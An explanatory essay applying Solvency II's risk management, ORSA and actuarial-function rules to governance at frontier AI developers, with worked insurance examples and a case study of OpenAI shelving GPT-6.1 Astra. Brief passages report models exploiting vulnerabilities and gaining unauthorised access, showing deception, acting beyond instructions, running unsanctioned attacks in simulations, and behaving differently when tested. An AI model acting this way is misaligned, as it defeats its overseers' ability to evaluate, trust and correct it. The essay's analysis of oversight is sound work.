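# The Solvency II risk management function and ORSA as templates for AI developers

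## Solvency II in outline, and the question for AI developers

Solvency II is the European Union's law on the supervision of insurance companies. It has applied since 1 January 2016 to all but the smallest insurers in the EU, and to reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Much of it covers how much money an insurer must set aside for the claims it expects, and how much more it must hold in case things go worse than expected. Its rules on management require every insurer to keep a risk management function and carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), in which it looks ahead at its own risks and reports the results to its supervisor.

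Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could in principle do something similar for the catastrophic risks of AI. How well that would work depends on what the exercise does for an insurer and why the law requires it.

### What an insurer promises

An insurer takes a premium now and promises to pay later if a specified event happens, such as a car crash, a house fire or a death. An annuity pays out if the customer is still alive. *The rationale for the prudential regulation and supervision of insurers* (Debbage and Dickinson, 2013) puts UK insurers' payments for 2011 at £9.3 billion in motor claims and £4.7 billion in property claims.

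Insurers collect premiums first and may pay claims decades later, or never, so managers have a long time in which to underprice policies or buy risky assets with the money. Insurance customers often can't notice this and go elsewhere, as customers in many other markets would. Few households can judge an insurer's finances, many choose on price alone, and a life insurance contract can run for decades with a penalty for leaving early. If the insurer fails, someone whose health has worsened since signing may have to pay far more for a replacement policy.

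Debbage and Dickinson argue that losses to customers justify public intervention only where it can correct the market failure behind them. Parts of the tourism industry, for example, protect the customers of failed firms without any supervision of the firms' finances. The case for intervention is stronger in insurance because customers have so little influence and because a failure can also hurt other people. HIH Insurance, an Australian company, dominated the market for builders' compulsory warranty insurance, largely because it charged too little. When it collapsed in 2001, no competitor was ready to step in, and the construction industry suffered significant disruption.

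The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the legal text of Solvency II, puts the protection of policyholders first. Financial stability and fair markets also count, but must not undermine that protection.

### What an insurer must hold

Protection starts with the balance sheet. On one side are the insurer's assets, mostly bonds, shares and property. On the other are its technical provisions, the money it sets aside for the claims and expenses it expects from its policies. The law values these by a thought experiment: how much would the insurer have to pay another insurer to take over all its obligations today? Most of that amount is the best estimate, which is the average of all future payments, weighted by probability and discounted to today's value:

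best estimate = Σ E(CFₜ) / (1 + rₜ)ᵗ

Here CFₜ is the net cash the insurer pays out in year t, and rₜ is the risk-free interest rate for that maturity. The rest is a risk margin, because anyone taking on uncertain obligations would charge more than their average cost. This margin equals the cost of holding the required capital against those obligations until they have all run off.

Own funds are the capital available to absorb losses. In the main they consist of assets minus liabilities, plus subordinated debt, whose holders get their money back only after the policyholders. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) sets how large the own funds must be. The European Union's directive defines it as the value-at-risk of the insurer's basic own funds, at a confidence level of 99.5%, over one year. If L is the fall in own funds over the next 12 months, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which

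P(L > x) ≤ 0.5%

Dieckhoff (2015), in *Understanding the Solvency II Balance Sheet*, puts this more simply, saying that the insurer needs enough capital to withstand the worst annual loss it would expect in 200 years. Dieckhoff was writing for EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which issues guidelines to national supervisors. No insurer has 200 comparable years of results, so the SCR always rests on a model as well as on data. Value-at-risk also marks only where the worst 0.5% of years begins and doesn't measure how bad those years get.

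Most insurers calculate their SCR with the standard formula, which the law prescribes. An invented example shows roughly how it works. Suppose an insurer has €120 million of assets, €90 million of technical provisions and no other debts, which leaves €30 million of own funds. The formula produces a separate charge for each type of risk, each at the 99.5% level: say €12 million for market risk (falling share prices, moving interest rates) and €10 million for underwriting risk (more claims than expected, or bigger ones). The two disasters will seldom strike in the same year, so the formula does not simply add the charges. It combines them using a correlation coefficient, and with a coefficient of 0.25 the result is

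√(12² + 10² + 2 × 0.25 × 12 × 10) ≈ €17.4 million

Adding €2.6 million for operational risk brings the SCR to about €20 million. The real formula has more modules, and it adjusts for taxes and for discretionary bonuses that the insurer could cut. The insurer's solvency ratio, its own funds divided by its SCR, is 150%.

Suppose that in a bad year the company loses €15 million on its investments and the claims it expects rise by €5 million. *The prudential regulation of insurers under Solvency II* points out that losses can hit both sides of the balance sheet at once. Own funds drop to €10 million, about half the SCR. The insurer can still pay the claims it expects, but its supervisor now watches it more closely, it must cancel or defer payments to investors, and it has six months to bring its own funds back above the SCR.

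The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is a lower threshold, calibrated to 85% confidence over one year. Subject to an absolute minimum in euros, it must be between 25% and 45% of the SCR, which here means between €5 million and €9 million. An insurer that falls below the MCR has about three months to recover. If it cannot, it may lose its authorisation.

Some insurers use an internal model in place of the standard formula. The supervisor has to approve the model first, and the insurer has to pass a "use test" by showing that the model plays a real part in its decisions. Swain and Swallow give the example of a company that sells household and travel insurance and is considering motor insurance. It should use its model to help make that decision, as well as for the annual calculation.

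### The three pillars

These capital rules and the rules for valuing assets and liabilities make up Pillar 1. Solvency II has three pillars, as do the Basel II rules for banks. *The three pillar approach*, a short guide from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, describes the pillars as three ways of avoiding insolvency, based on capital, governance and information.

Pillar 2 covers governance and supervision. It exists because holding capital is a poor way to deal with some risks. Swain and Swallow mention cyber risk, which is hard to quantify, and the effects of climate change, which may be small over the single year that the SCR covers but large over the life of a business plan. Under Pillar 2, every insurer must have four key functions: risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial. A function is the capacity to do a particular governance job, which a department, a single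 person or an outside expert can supply. The risk management function helps the company run its system for identifying, measuring and reporting risks.

The ORSA also belongs to Pillar 2. The European Union's directive makes it part of the risk management system and requires the company to take it into account in strategic decisions. In it, the company judges its overall solvency needs based on its own risks and plans, and may well conclude that it should hold more than the SCR. That conclusion does not change its legal capital requirement, because the directive rules out using the ORSA to calculate one. To make the company hold more, a supervisor must use a separate power, the capital add-on, which is available only in cases the law lists. The last part of Pillar 2 is the supervisory review process, in which the supervisor regularly examines the company.

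Under Pillar 3, each insurer publishes an annual solvency and financial condition report and privately sends its supervisor further information. Publication is meant to help investors and customers compare insurers and put pressure on weak ones. Most households can tell little about an insurer, so the pressure presumably comes more from investors and large corporate customers.

### Why governance rules joined the capital rules

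European insurance directives date back to the 1970s. Solvency I, the last version before Solvency II, came into force in 2004 as a stopgap. It set a life insurer's required capital as a percentage of its claims provisions, so a company that prudently set aside more for claims also had to hold more capital. The basic EU rules also ignored the risks in insurers' assets. Better formulas could fix both faults, but the argument for adding governance rules came from a study of insurers that had got into trouble.

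The European Commission began the review that led to Solvency II in May 2001, and Europe's insurance supervisors set up a working group to draw lessons from past cases. *Prudential Supervision of Insurance Undertakings* (McDonnell, 2002) presents the results. It is usually called the Sharma report, after the group's chairman, Paul Sharma of the UK's Financial Services Authority.

The group first sent out questionnaires on failures and near misses between 1996 and 2001. Respondents mostly blamed technical decisions, such as poor investments or poor underwriting. But when the supervisors pooled confidential information on 21 cases and traced each one back from the loss, they found that a problem with the people who ran or controlled the company had preceded the bad investment or underpriced policy in every case. Some managers lacked the skill or experience their jobs required, and some parent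 companies had used the insurer's money for their own strategic purposes. In 19 of the 21 cases, nobody identified and addressed the problem before outside events had serious effects.

A supervisor sent insurers a survey asking them to assess their own exposure to falling interest rates, which are dangerous for a company that has guaranteed its customers a fixed return. At one life insurer, management and the company's own actuary did a superficial review and reported no problems. The company breached its solvency margin shortly afterwards.

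The study has limits. The group picked its cases to cover the main types of risk, so a score of 21 out of 21 does not measure how often bad management causes insurers in general to fail. The supervisors also knew how each case ended, and a company in trouble tends to look badly run in hindsight. However, members of the group could often recall another insurer that had faced the same shock, such as the storms of December 1999, without serious difficulty. The insurer that got into difficulty nearly always had some weakness in its management or operations that the other lacked. This comparison was informal, but it is decent evidence that capital rules alone miss something, though it doesn't show how much.

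McDonnell still considered capital necessary because bad management is hard to detect and cure, and supervisors need capital to cover the problems they miss. Bernardino (2017), then chairman of EIOPA, likewise wrote in *Learning lessons from Solvency II* that insurers had failed as much through poor management and bad risk decisions as through thin capital. He had been one of Portugal's members of the Sharma group, so his agreement is not really independent.

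The EU adopted the Solvency II directive on 25 November 2009, but it did not apply until 1 January 2016. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires member states to apply revised rules from 30 January 2027, and EIOPA (2026) announced in July that it had delivered all the guidelines and draft standards it owed under the review. The revised rules give governance more weight by requiring supervisors to review each insurer's system of governance regularly as part of their financial supervision.

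### The question for frontier developers

Frontier developers, like insurers, know a great deal about their own risks that outsiders do not. An insurer has the contracts, the claims records and the business plan. A developer has the training data, the test results and the experience of using its models in-house. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that much of the relevant technical expertise is inside the companies. It also says that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A regulator who lacks the developer's knowledge can hardly write the risk assessment alone, but can require the developer to write one and then check it.

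Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for evidence of how they manage risk. Signatories of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that supports the AI Act, send the European Commission's AI Office a model report covering the model's risks and safeguards. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own risk management practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. It also gives state bodies a role in verifying developers' claims.

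Unlike a report on one model, an ORSA covers the whole company and is repeated regularly. The question is whether a frontier developer could carry out a similar self-assessment of catastrophic risk, and whether anyone should trust the result. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that an AI model contributes to mass casualties or to damage on a comparable scale. The Sharma findings give some reason to want such an assessment, since insurance is not the only industry with managers who are out of their depth. However, checking the result looks harder than in insurance. The median national supervisor in the Sharma group's survey oversaw 302 insurers and so had plenty of companies to compare, while there are few frontier developers. AI law also has nothing like the standard formula, which gives an insurance supervisor a number to compare with the company's own view.

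The largest difference is who suffers the loss. In an ORSA, an insurer assesses whether it can bear its own losses. That is a fair proxy for policyholders' safety, because they stand to lose money the insurer owes them. In the invented example above, the insurer would have to lose €30 million of own funds before any expected claim was in danger. The proxy is imperfect even in insurance, since a calculation of own funds would not include the harm to builders who could not get cover after HIH collapsed. For catastrophic AI risk it hardly works at all. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, most of the victims will be strangers to the developer, with no contract and no claim on its balance sheet unless a court grants one, and money cannot undo the deaths. A developer could honestly show that it would survive every loss it can foresee without measuring the risk to the public.

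## Setting up the risk management function

A company needs someone to prepare its self-assessment who can also bring the board bad news. In an insurer, this is largely the job of the risk management function. Solvency II sets the function's tasks and protects its independence, but leaves the final decision on any risk with the board. A frontier developer that wanted a similar function would have to settle further questions, such as whether a risk officer can block a product.

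### The legal mandate

Article 44 of the Solvency II directive requires insurers to manage risks continuously and to assess them both individually and in combination, since one event can cause several kinds of loss. The risk management system must cover at least underwriting and reserving, the match between assets and liabilities, investments, liquidity and concentration, operational risk, and reinsurance. It must also cover risks that the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) leaves out. The risk management function helps run this system, but each risk stays with the managers already responsible for it, so an underwriting manager still manages underwriting risk.

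Article 269 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35, which supplements the directive with binding rules, sets out the function's tasks. The function helps the board and the other key functions operate the risk management system, monitors the company's overall risk profile and looks for emerging risks. It also reports in detail on exposures and advises the board on strategic matters such as mergers and major projects. That advice is useful only if the function learns of a project while the board can still change it.

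If the insurer uses an internal model, the risk management function must also design, implement, test, validate and document it, and tell the board where it needs improving. On a plain reading, these duties would let the same people build a model and then declare it sound, so Article 241 of the delegated regulation requires that whoever validates the model be free from influence by those who develop and run it. AI developers have the same problem when a team designs a test for dangerous capabilities and then decides whether the test was good enough.

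Article 268 of the delegated regulation contains the main independence rules. The company must place each key function within the organisation so that nothing compromises the function's ability to work objectively, fairly and independently. Each function's staff may contact any employee on their own initiative. They must have the authority, resources and expertise they need, and unrestricted access to the relevant information. If they find a major problem in their area, they must promptly report it to the board.

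None of this lets them overrule anyone. Article 40 of the directive gives the board ultimate responsibility for the company's compliance with the law. Even when internal audit reports a failing, Article 47 leaves the board to decide what to do.

The insurer in the earlier invented example has €30 million of own funds and an SCR of €20 million. Suppose its board has approved a risk tolerance limit that requires the solvency ratio to stay above 130%. The sales director proposes a large expansion into motor insurance, which would raise the SCR to €26 million and cut the ratio to 30/26, or about 115%. The risk management function can check the figures and tell the board that the plan breaks the limit, but it can't forbid the expansion. The board can then shrink the plan, raise about €3.8 million of new capital, or lower the limit. The law doesn't prohibit lowering the limit while the insurer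 still meets its SCR, but the directors have to do so knowingly, and the supervisor can later ask them why.

### The fit-and-proper test

Article 42 of the directive requires everyone who effectively runs an insurer or holds a key function to be "fit" and "proper". Fit means having adequate qualifications, knowledge and experience for sound and prudent management, and proper means being of good repute and integrity. Under Article 273 of the delegated regulation, a fitness assessment should consider the person's particular duties, and a propriety assessment should look at honesty, financial soundness and any criminal or supervisory record. The company makes the assessment, then notifies the supervisor of the appointment and sends the information needed to check it.

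The Sharma findings are a good reason to test the people in charge, but the test is a fairly weak filter. A criminal record check won't catch an honest manager who lacks the ability to do the job, and a good CV doesn't show how someone will behave when the chief executive disagrees with them.

The European Union's 2025 amendments strengthen these rules from 30 January 2027. A new Article 41(2a) requires an insurer to appoint different people to the four key functions, and each function must work independently of the others. The 2009 text had no such rule. Even so, in companies that qualify as small and non-complex, or that get their supervisor's approval in advance, the heads of risk management, compliance and the actuarial function may hold other posts, including a seat on the board, but may not run internal audit. The company must manage any conflicts of interest, and the person must still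 be able to do the job.

A new Article 42(4) lets supervisors require an insurer to remove a key function holder who is not fit and proper. Insurers will also have to give the supervisor reasons whenever they replace a key function holder. If a head of risk left soon after a dispute with the chief executive, the supervisor would have an explanation it could test. Another amendment requires the insurer's internal review of governance to assess the board's composition and effectiveness, which matters because the board can reject the risk management function's advice.

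A frontier developer could copy the propriety test almost unchanged. The fitness test is harder to copy because actuaries have exams and professional bodies, while there is no settled qualification for judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

### Four design choices

#### Advice or veto

Solvency II lets the risk function advise on decisions but not veto them, which keeps responsibility with the people who take the risk. A head of risk who can veto products shares responsibility for every product they approve, and a sales director who has that approval may stop worrying about the risk. Managers also have a reason to tell as little as possible to someone who can block their plans.

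But managers can easily ignore advice when a launch date is near. The case for a veto is stronger in AI than in insurance because strangers would bear the loss and nobody could reverse it. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies. Postponing a launch would lose the developer some revenue and perhaps some customers.

One compromise is to let the head of risk stop a release. Only the board can lift the stop, and it must give its reasons in writing. The board still makes the final decision, as in Solvency II, but the release does not go ahead while the board is deciding.

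#### Reporting to the chief executive or the board

A head of risk who reports to the chief executive attends the daily meetings and hears of plans early, whereas the board may meet only a few times a year. But the chief executive often wants a launch to go ahead, and may control the head of risk's pay and job.

Article 268 requires each key function to report to the board, which the law calls the "administrative, management or supervisory body" because the term has to fit different national company structures. But where a company has separate management and supervisory boards, reporting to the management board means reporting to executives.

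There is some evidence from banking. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that in the crisis of 2007–08, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere. But banks choose their own reporting lines, so the reporting line may not have caused the difference. Cautious banks may have chosen both the stricter structure and safer loans.

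The head of risk can also report to both the chief executive and the board. In this arrangement, the head of risk works with the chief executive day to day but meets outside directors without executives present. Only the board can appoint or dismiss the head of risk or set their pay.

#### Generalists or technical staff

Generalists are more likely to see how risks in different parts of the company combine, but they may be unable to challenge a technical result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, which is difficult for someone who has never done such testing.

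Specialists can make that judgement, but they tend to come from the same small field as the researchers they check, and may hope to return to it. They may also concentrate on the risks they know. A generalist could lead the function well enough with technical staff who had their own access to the models and enough computing power to repeat a test.

#### Pay tied to results

Solvency II allows variable pay for risk staff, but Article 275 of the delegated regulation requires it to be independent of the results of the units they oversee. An insurer with several lines of business can meet this requirement. But a frontier developer may depend on one family of models, and if it pays its staff partly in shares, a risk officer stands to gain from the same launch as everyone else.

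Paying risk staff only in cash would weaken that link, but it could make the posts hard to fill when research jobs at the same company come with shares. Giving risk staff shares that they must hold for a long time would partly help, since they would then lose money if a disaster followed the launch. It would not help much with a disaster whose losses fall outside the company.

### Lines of defence in AI companies

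Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies divide up risk management in the way many financial companies do. The three lines look roughly like this:

| Line | At an insurer | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First: takes risks and manages them | Underwriters, investment managers | Research and product teams |
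| Second: supports, monitors and challenges the first | Risk management, compliance and actuarial functions | Risk and compliance teams, with safety and security specialists |
| Third: checks that the other two work | Internal audit | Internal audit |

Schuett argued that the model could help a developer find risks that no team covers and help its board oversee management. In a follow-up paper that first circulated in 2023, Schuett argued specifically for the third line, an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Schuett acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence on how well the three lines work, even in industries that have long used them. The model also does not specify how much authority the second line has, so a company could assign every role in the table and still ignore its risk team.

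The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure. Its safety and security chapter (2025) commits signatories to allocate responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A signatory can satisfy this commitment with the following arrangement:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process.
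- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risks.
- A head of internal audit or similar person provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

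The code allows simpler arrangements for smaller companies. It also commits signatories to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture, for instance by letting staff challenge decisions. The separation between the monitoring executive and the core business resembles the independence rule in Solvency II. However, the code has no fit-and-proper test through which the AI Office could reject a company's choice of risk officer.

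### Risk roles at frontier developers

Company practice varies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, since revised, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model could go ahead, which is much more authority than an insurer's head of risk has. That month, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. Kaplan had the seniority and technical knowledge for it, but a chief science officer presumably also has some responsibility for research, and the EU code tries to avoid that overlap. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied more on internal committees, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

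OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, separates advice from decisions. A Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. This is close to the Solvency II arrangement, except that the advisers are company leaders from different departments, some of whom may run work that creates the risk.

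OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law. The framework's short section on responsibility assigns Californian compliance to one legal entity and European compliance to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. It does not name an executive in charge of monitoring, though the framework is a public summary and OpenAI may well have told the AI Office more. The Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Compliance Officer are among those who can propose changes to the framework, but that right is a small part of what Article 268 would give them.

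These roles can also change quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, OpenAI has specialists for each risk. Solvency II would add a duty to look at the risks together, and Jain or someone under Jain would need the time and staff to do it.

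### Who could stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the decision as a delay. OpenAI planned to build later versions from the same base model.

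The decision was commercially awkward. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The testers' concerns evidently reached a person or group with the power to act on them, who did so despite the commercial drawbacks. This is decent evidence that the advisory part of OpenAI's system can work.

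It is less clear who had the final say. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but neither fact shows who made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership could have approved or rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The board's committee could also have blocked a release. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until it had resolved safety concerns, and an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirmed that it could halt one. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and the agreement kept the committee's chair off the board of the for-profit company. This makes the committee more independent of sales than most insurers' boards are.

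People further down had less protection. If the leadership had wanted to launch, the researchers' advice alone could not have stopped it. The written standard was also weak. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it describes most of its tiers for loss of control, the category that includes deception and unauthorised action, as exploratory. A risk officer can defend a stop more easily by pointing to a limit the board has already approved than by arguing about where the limit should be. The company can also rewrite its own rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after an Astra model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber risk. The revision may make the framework stricter, but neither an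 insurer nor its board could change the law that protects the risk function.

Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should make it alone, since competitors may be less careful and the incentive to release is strong. The article also cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, a version OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI therefore released Astra but stopped a later model that appears to have related faults. One stopped release isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI's process had become stricter or the later model was worse.

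A risk function is properly tested only when it objects to something the chief executive wants to do. If everyone at OpenAI agreed about GPT-6.1 Astra, that decision did not test the function's protections, because nobody had to use them.

### How the function fails and what an outsider can check

Low status is a common weakness of risk functions. HBOS, a British bank, came close to collapse in 2008. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) found in *An accident waiting to happen* that the group's risk function had low standing compared with the lending divisions, and that successive heads of risk lacked expertise in risk management. Although the function existed, senior managers did not need to take it seriously.

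Lack of access is harder to see from outside. A risk team that receives only the summaries the product team chooses to send can write a thorough report based on the wrong facts. Risk staff who also own the product know it well, but they must criticise their own work and perhaps delay their own launch. An AI company can end up with this arrangement unintentionally, because the people who best understand a safeguard are usually the ones who built it.

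An outsider with a supervisor's powers could check for these faults without being able to judge the models:

- **Authority:** Who can appoint, dismiss and set the pay of the head of risk? The employment contract and the board's rules should agree with the organisation chart.
- **Timing:** When did the function first see a major project, and when did the board approve it? If the dates are a day apart, the function had little influence.
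- **Disagreement:** How often did the function advise against something, and what happened next? A file with no objections over several launches more likely points to a timid function than to perfect products.
- **Access:** Can risk staff obtain a test result, or repeat the test, without the research team's permission? The reviewer can ask them to do it on the spot.
- **Incidents:** How long did it take for news of a serious incident to reach the head of risk and the board?
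- **Separation:** Does anyone who signs the risk assessment also have a launch target?
- **Departures:** Why did the last head of risk leave? The reviewer should ask that person as well as the company.

The reviewer should pick the cases, since a company will naturally offer the ones that went well. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the useful documents would be the testers' first warning, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the leadership's reply and any board committee minutes. These would show who decided and whether anyone was overruled.

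The public can check far less. They can see whether a framework names a monitoring executive, whether that person also runs research, and whether the company explains changes to the post. They usually can't see an overruled objection unless someone leaks it.

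## The actuarial function as an independent technical check

An insurer's risk management function can warn the board that a plan breaks a limit, but the warning depends on estimated figures. The most important of these is usually the technical provisions, the money the company sets aside for future claims. This amount has to be estimated because many of the claims haven't happened yet. If the estimate is too low, own funds and the solvency ratio look too high. Solvency II makes another key function, the actuarial function, responsible for checking the estimate.

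Actuaries use statistics and financial mathematics to estimate what uncertain events will cost. At a life insurer, they might estimate how many customers will die each year and what the company will owe their families. At a motor insurer, they estimate how many accidents customers will have and what the repairs will cost. Insurers use these estimates to set their prices as well as their provisions.

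### What Article 48 requires

Article 48 of the Solvency II Directive requires the actuarial function to coordinate the calculation of technical provisions. The function must make sure the methods, models and assumptions are appropriate, assess the data, and compare past estimates with what happened. It must also tell the board how reliable the result is.

Article 272 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires actuaries to sort policies into groups with similar risks, since an average across young and old drivers, for example, becomes misleading when the mix changes. They must explain any material change in the calculation from one year to the next, and show the board how much the provisions would change if each major risk turned out differently. They must also clearly state any concerns about whether the provisions are adequate.

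The function also gives the board an opinion on the company's underwriting policy, its rules on which risks to insure and at what price. This opinion must cover whether premiums will be enough to pay future claims and expenses, and must consider anti-selection, in which a product gradually attracts the customers most likely to claim. Its opinion on reinsurance covers whether the reinsurers can pay and how much protection would be left in a very bad year. EIOPA expects both opinions to describe alternatives, so that the board can choose between them.

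The actuarial function also helps the risk management function, particularly with the models behind the capital requirements and with the ORSA. An ORSA has to consider whether the company will keep meeting the rules on technical provisions, and the actuaries know best where the estimates behind those provisions are weak.

At least once a year, the actuarial function must give the board a written report on all its tasks and their results. The report must identify any deficiencies and recommend how to fix them. The board can still reject the advice, but the warning will be on file, where a supervisor can find it.

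### Comparing estimates with experience

Suppose the insurer in the earlier invented example sells income protection, which pays customers a monthly sum while they are too ill to work. Four years ago its actuaries forecast what it would pay each year to the customers it already had. The results, in millions of euros, are:

| Year | Expected claims | Actual claims | Gap | Gap as % of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
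| 1 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 2 | 21.0 | 22.1 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 3 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 11% |
| Total | 86.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 7% |

After the first year, the actuaries could fairly have blamed chance. Suppose that even with a good forecast, claims in a single year have a standard deviation of 4% of the expected amount. A gap of 3% is then unremarkable. Over four years, however, good and bad luck should partly cancel out. If the years are independent, the standard deviation of the four-year total is

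0.04 × √(20² + 21² + 22² + 23²) ≈ €1.7 million

The actual gap is about 3.5 times that. If the forecast were sound and its errors roughly normal, a shortfall this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 attempts. The gap has also grown every year, so the actuaries look for a cause. They find that the number of new claims matches the forecast, but people are taking longer to return to work than the model assumes, so old claims accumulate and the gap widens.

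Under EIOPA's guidelines, the function should report a material gap like this to the board, investigate the causes and, where applicable, propose changes to the assumptions or the model, supported by evidence. Here it would report that the assumed recovery rate is too optimistic, recommend a slower one based on the four years of data, and state the cost. If the company's €90 million of technical provisions all depend on the same assumption and have to rise by 7%, they increase by €6.3 million. Leaving aside tax and any change in the SCR, own funds fall from €30 million to €23.7 million and the solvency ratio drops from 150% to about 118%, below the board's limit of 130%.

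A chief executive would much rather hear that the company had four unlucky years than that its estimates were wrong. A routine comparison of estimates with actual results helps, because nobody has to accuse a colleague of a mistake to start it. Article 264 of the delegated regulation requires insurers to validate their technical provisions at least once a year, and again whenever there are signs that the data, assumptions or methods no longer fit.

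### When the same people calculate and check

The actuaries who find the gap may also have chosen the recovery rate. Milliman's *Solvency II Update* (2013), a consultancy's briefing for insurers, gave the example of a conflict of interest in which the actuarial function both calculates the technical provisions and coordinates the calculation. People who built an estimate have a reason to find it sound, and even in good faith they may miss the same error twice.

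Solvency II allows the actuarial function to both calculate technical provisions and validate them. Under EIOPA's explanatory text, each insurer decides who does the calculation, but it must be able to demonstrate that calculation and validation are independent. The degree of separation depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the risks. A large insurer can have one team calculate and another team, under a different manager, validate. A small insurer may employ only one or two actuaries, and could pay an outside firm to recalculate a sample. EIOPA suggests rotating assignments, second signatures and peer review for internal auditors, and an actuarial team could use all three.

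Two separate teams can still share a mistake if they learned the same method. Comparing forecasts with actual claims is a stronger check, because the claims don't depend on who made the forecast.

Hadjistyllis (2026) reports in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* that EIOPA consulted on deleting about 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on governance, with effect from 30 January 2027. EIOPA argued that the revised rules make these guidelines redundant or that insurers already follow them. The European actuaries' association replied that insurers may follow a practice consistently only because the guideline exists. Deleting a guideline would not remove the duties in Article 272, which come from binding law.

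### What an AI counterpart would check

A frontier developer's decisions depend on estimates, such as how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work. A small technical function, separate from the teams that build and test the models, could check these estimates much as the actuarial function checks an insurer's technical provisions.

#### Whether capability tests measure what they claim

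Suppose a developer concludes that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon because it did badly on a multiple-choice virology exam. The exam mostly measures recall, whereas a person in a laboratory would more likely want help with a failed experiment, over many conversations and with search tools available. The reviewer should ask for a test closer to that situation, and should rerun the existing one with better prompts and more attempts to see whether the score rises much. If the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested, a reassuring result may also be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

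#### Whether test data are sound

If the exam questions and answers were in the model's training data, a high score may only reflect memorization. If the answer key contains errors, a capable model will lose marks for correct answers. The reviewer can check for the first problem by writing new questions and for the second by having experts check a sample of the key.

A small test gives an imprecise score even when every question is good. A model that answers 20 out of 50 questions correctly has scored 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 55%. If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, this test cannot show that the model is below that threshold. Actuaries have to tell the board how uncertain their estimates are, and a developer's reviewer could easily report the uncertainty in every score.

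#### Whether earlier forecasts came true

Developers have to prepare safeguards before a model needs them, so they need forecasts of what the next models will be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, with the outcomes. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had not expected a score that high until about 2030, so a developer that timed its safeguards by a similar forecast would have been more than three years late.

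Todd then looked for the causes, as an actuary would have to do. Todd had been unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and so forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also underestimated how scores compound. On the trend Todd describes, going from 10% to 20% is the same size of step as going from 2% to 4%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterwards.

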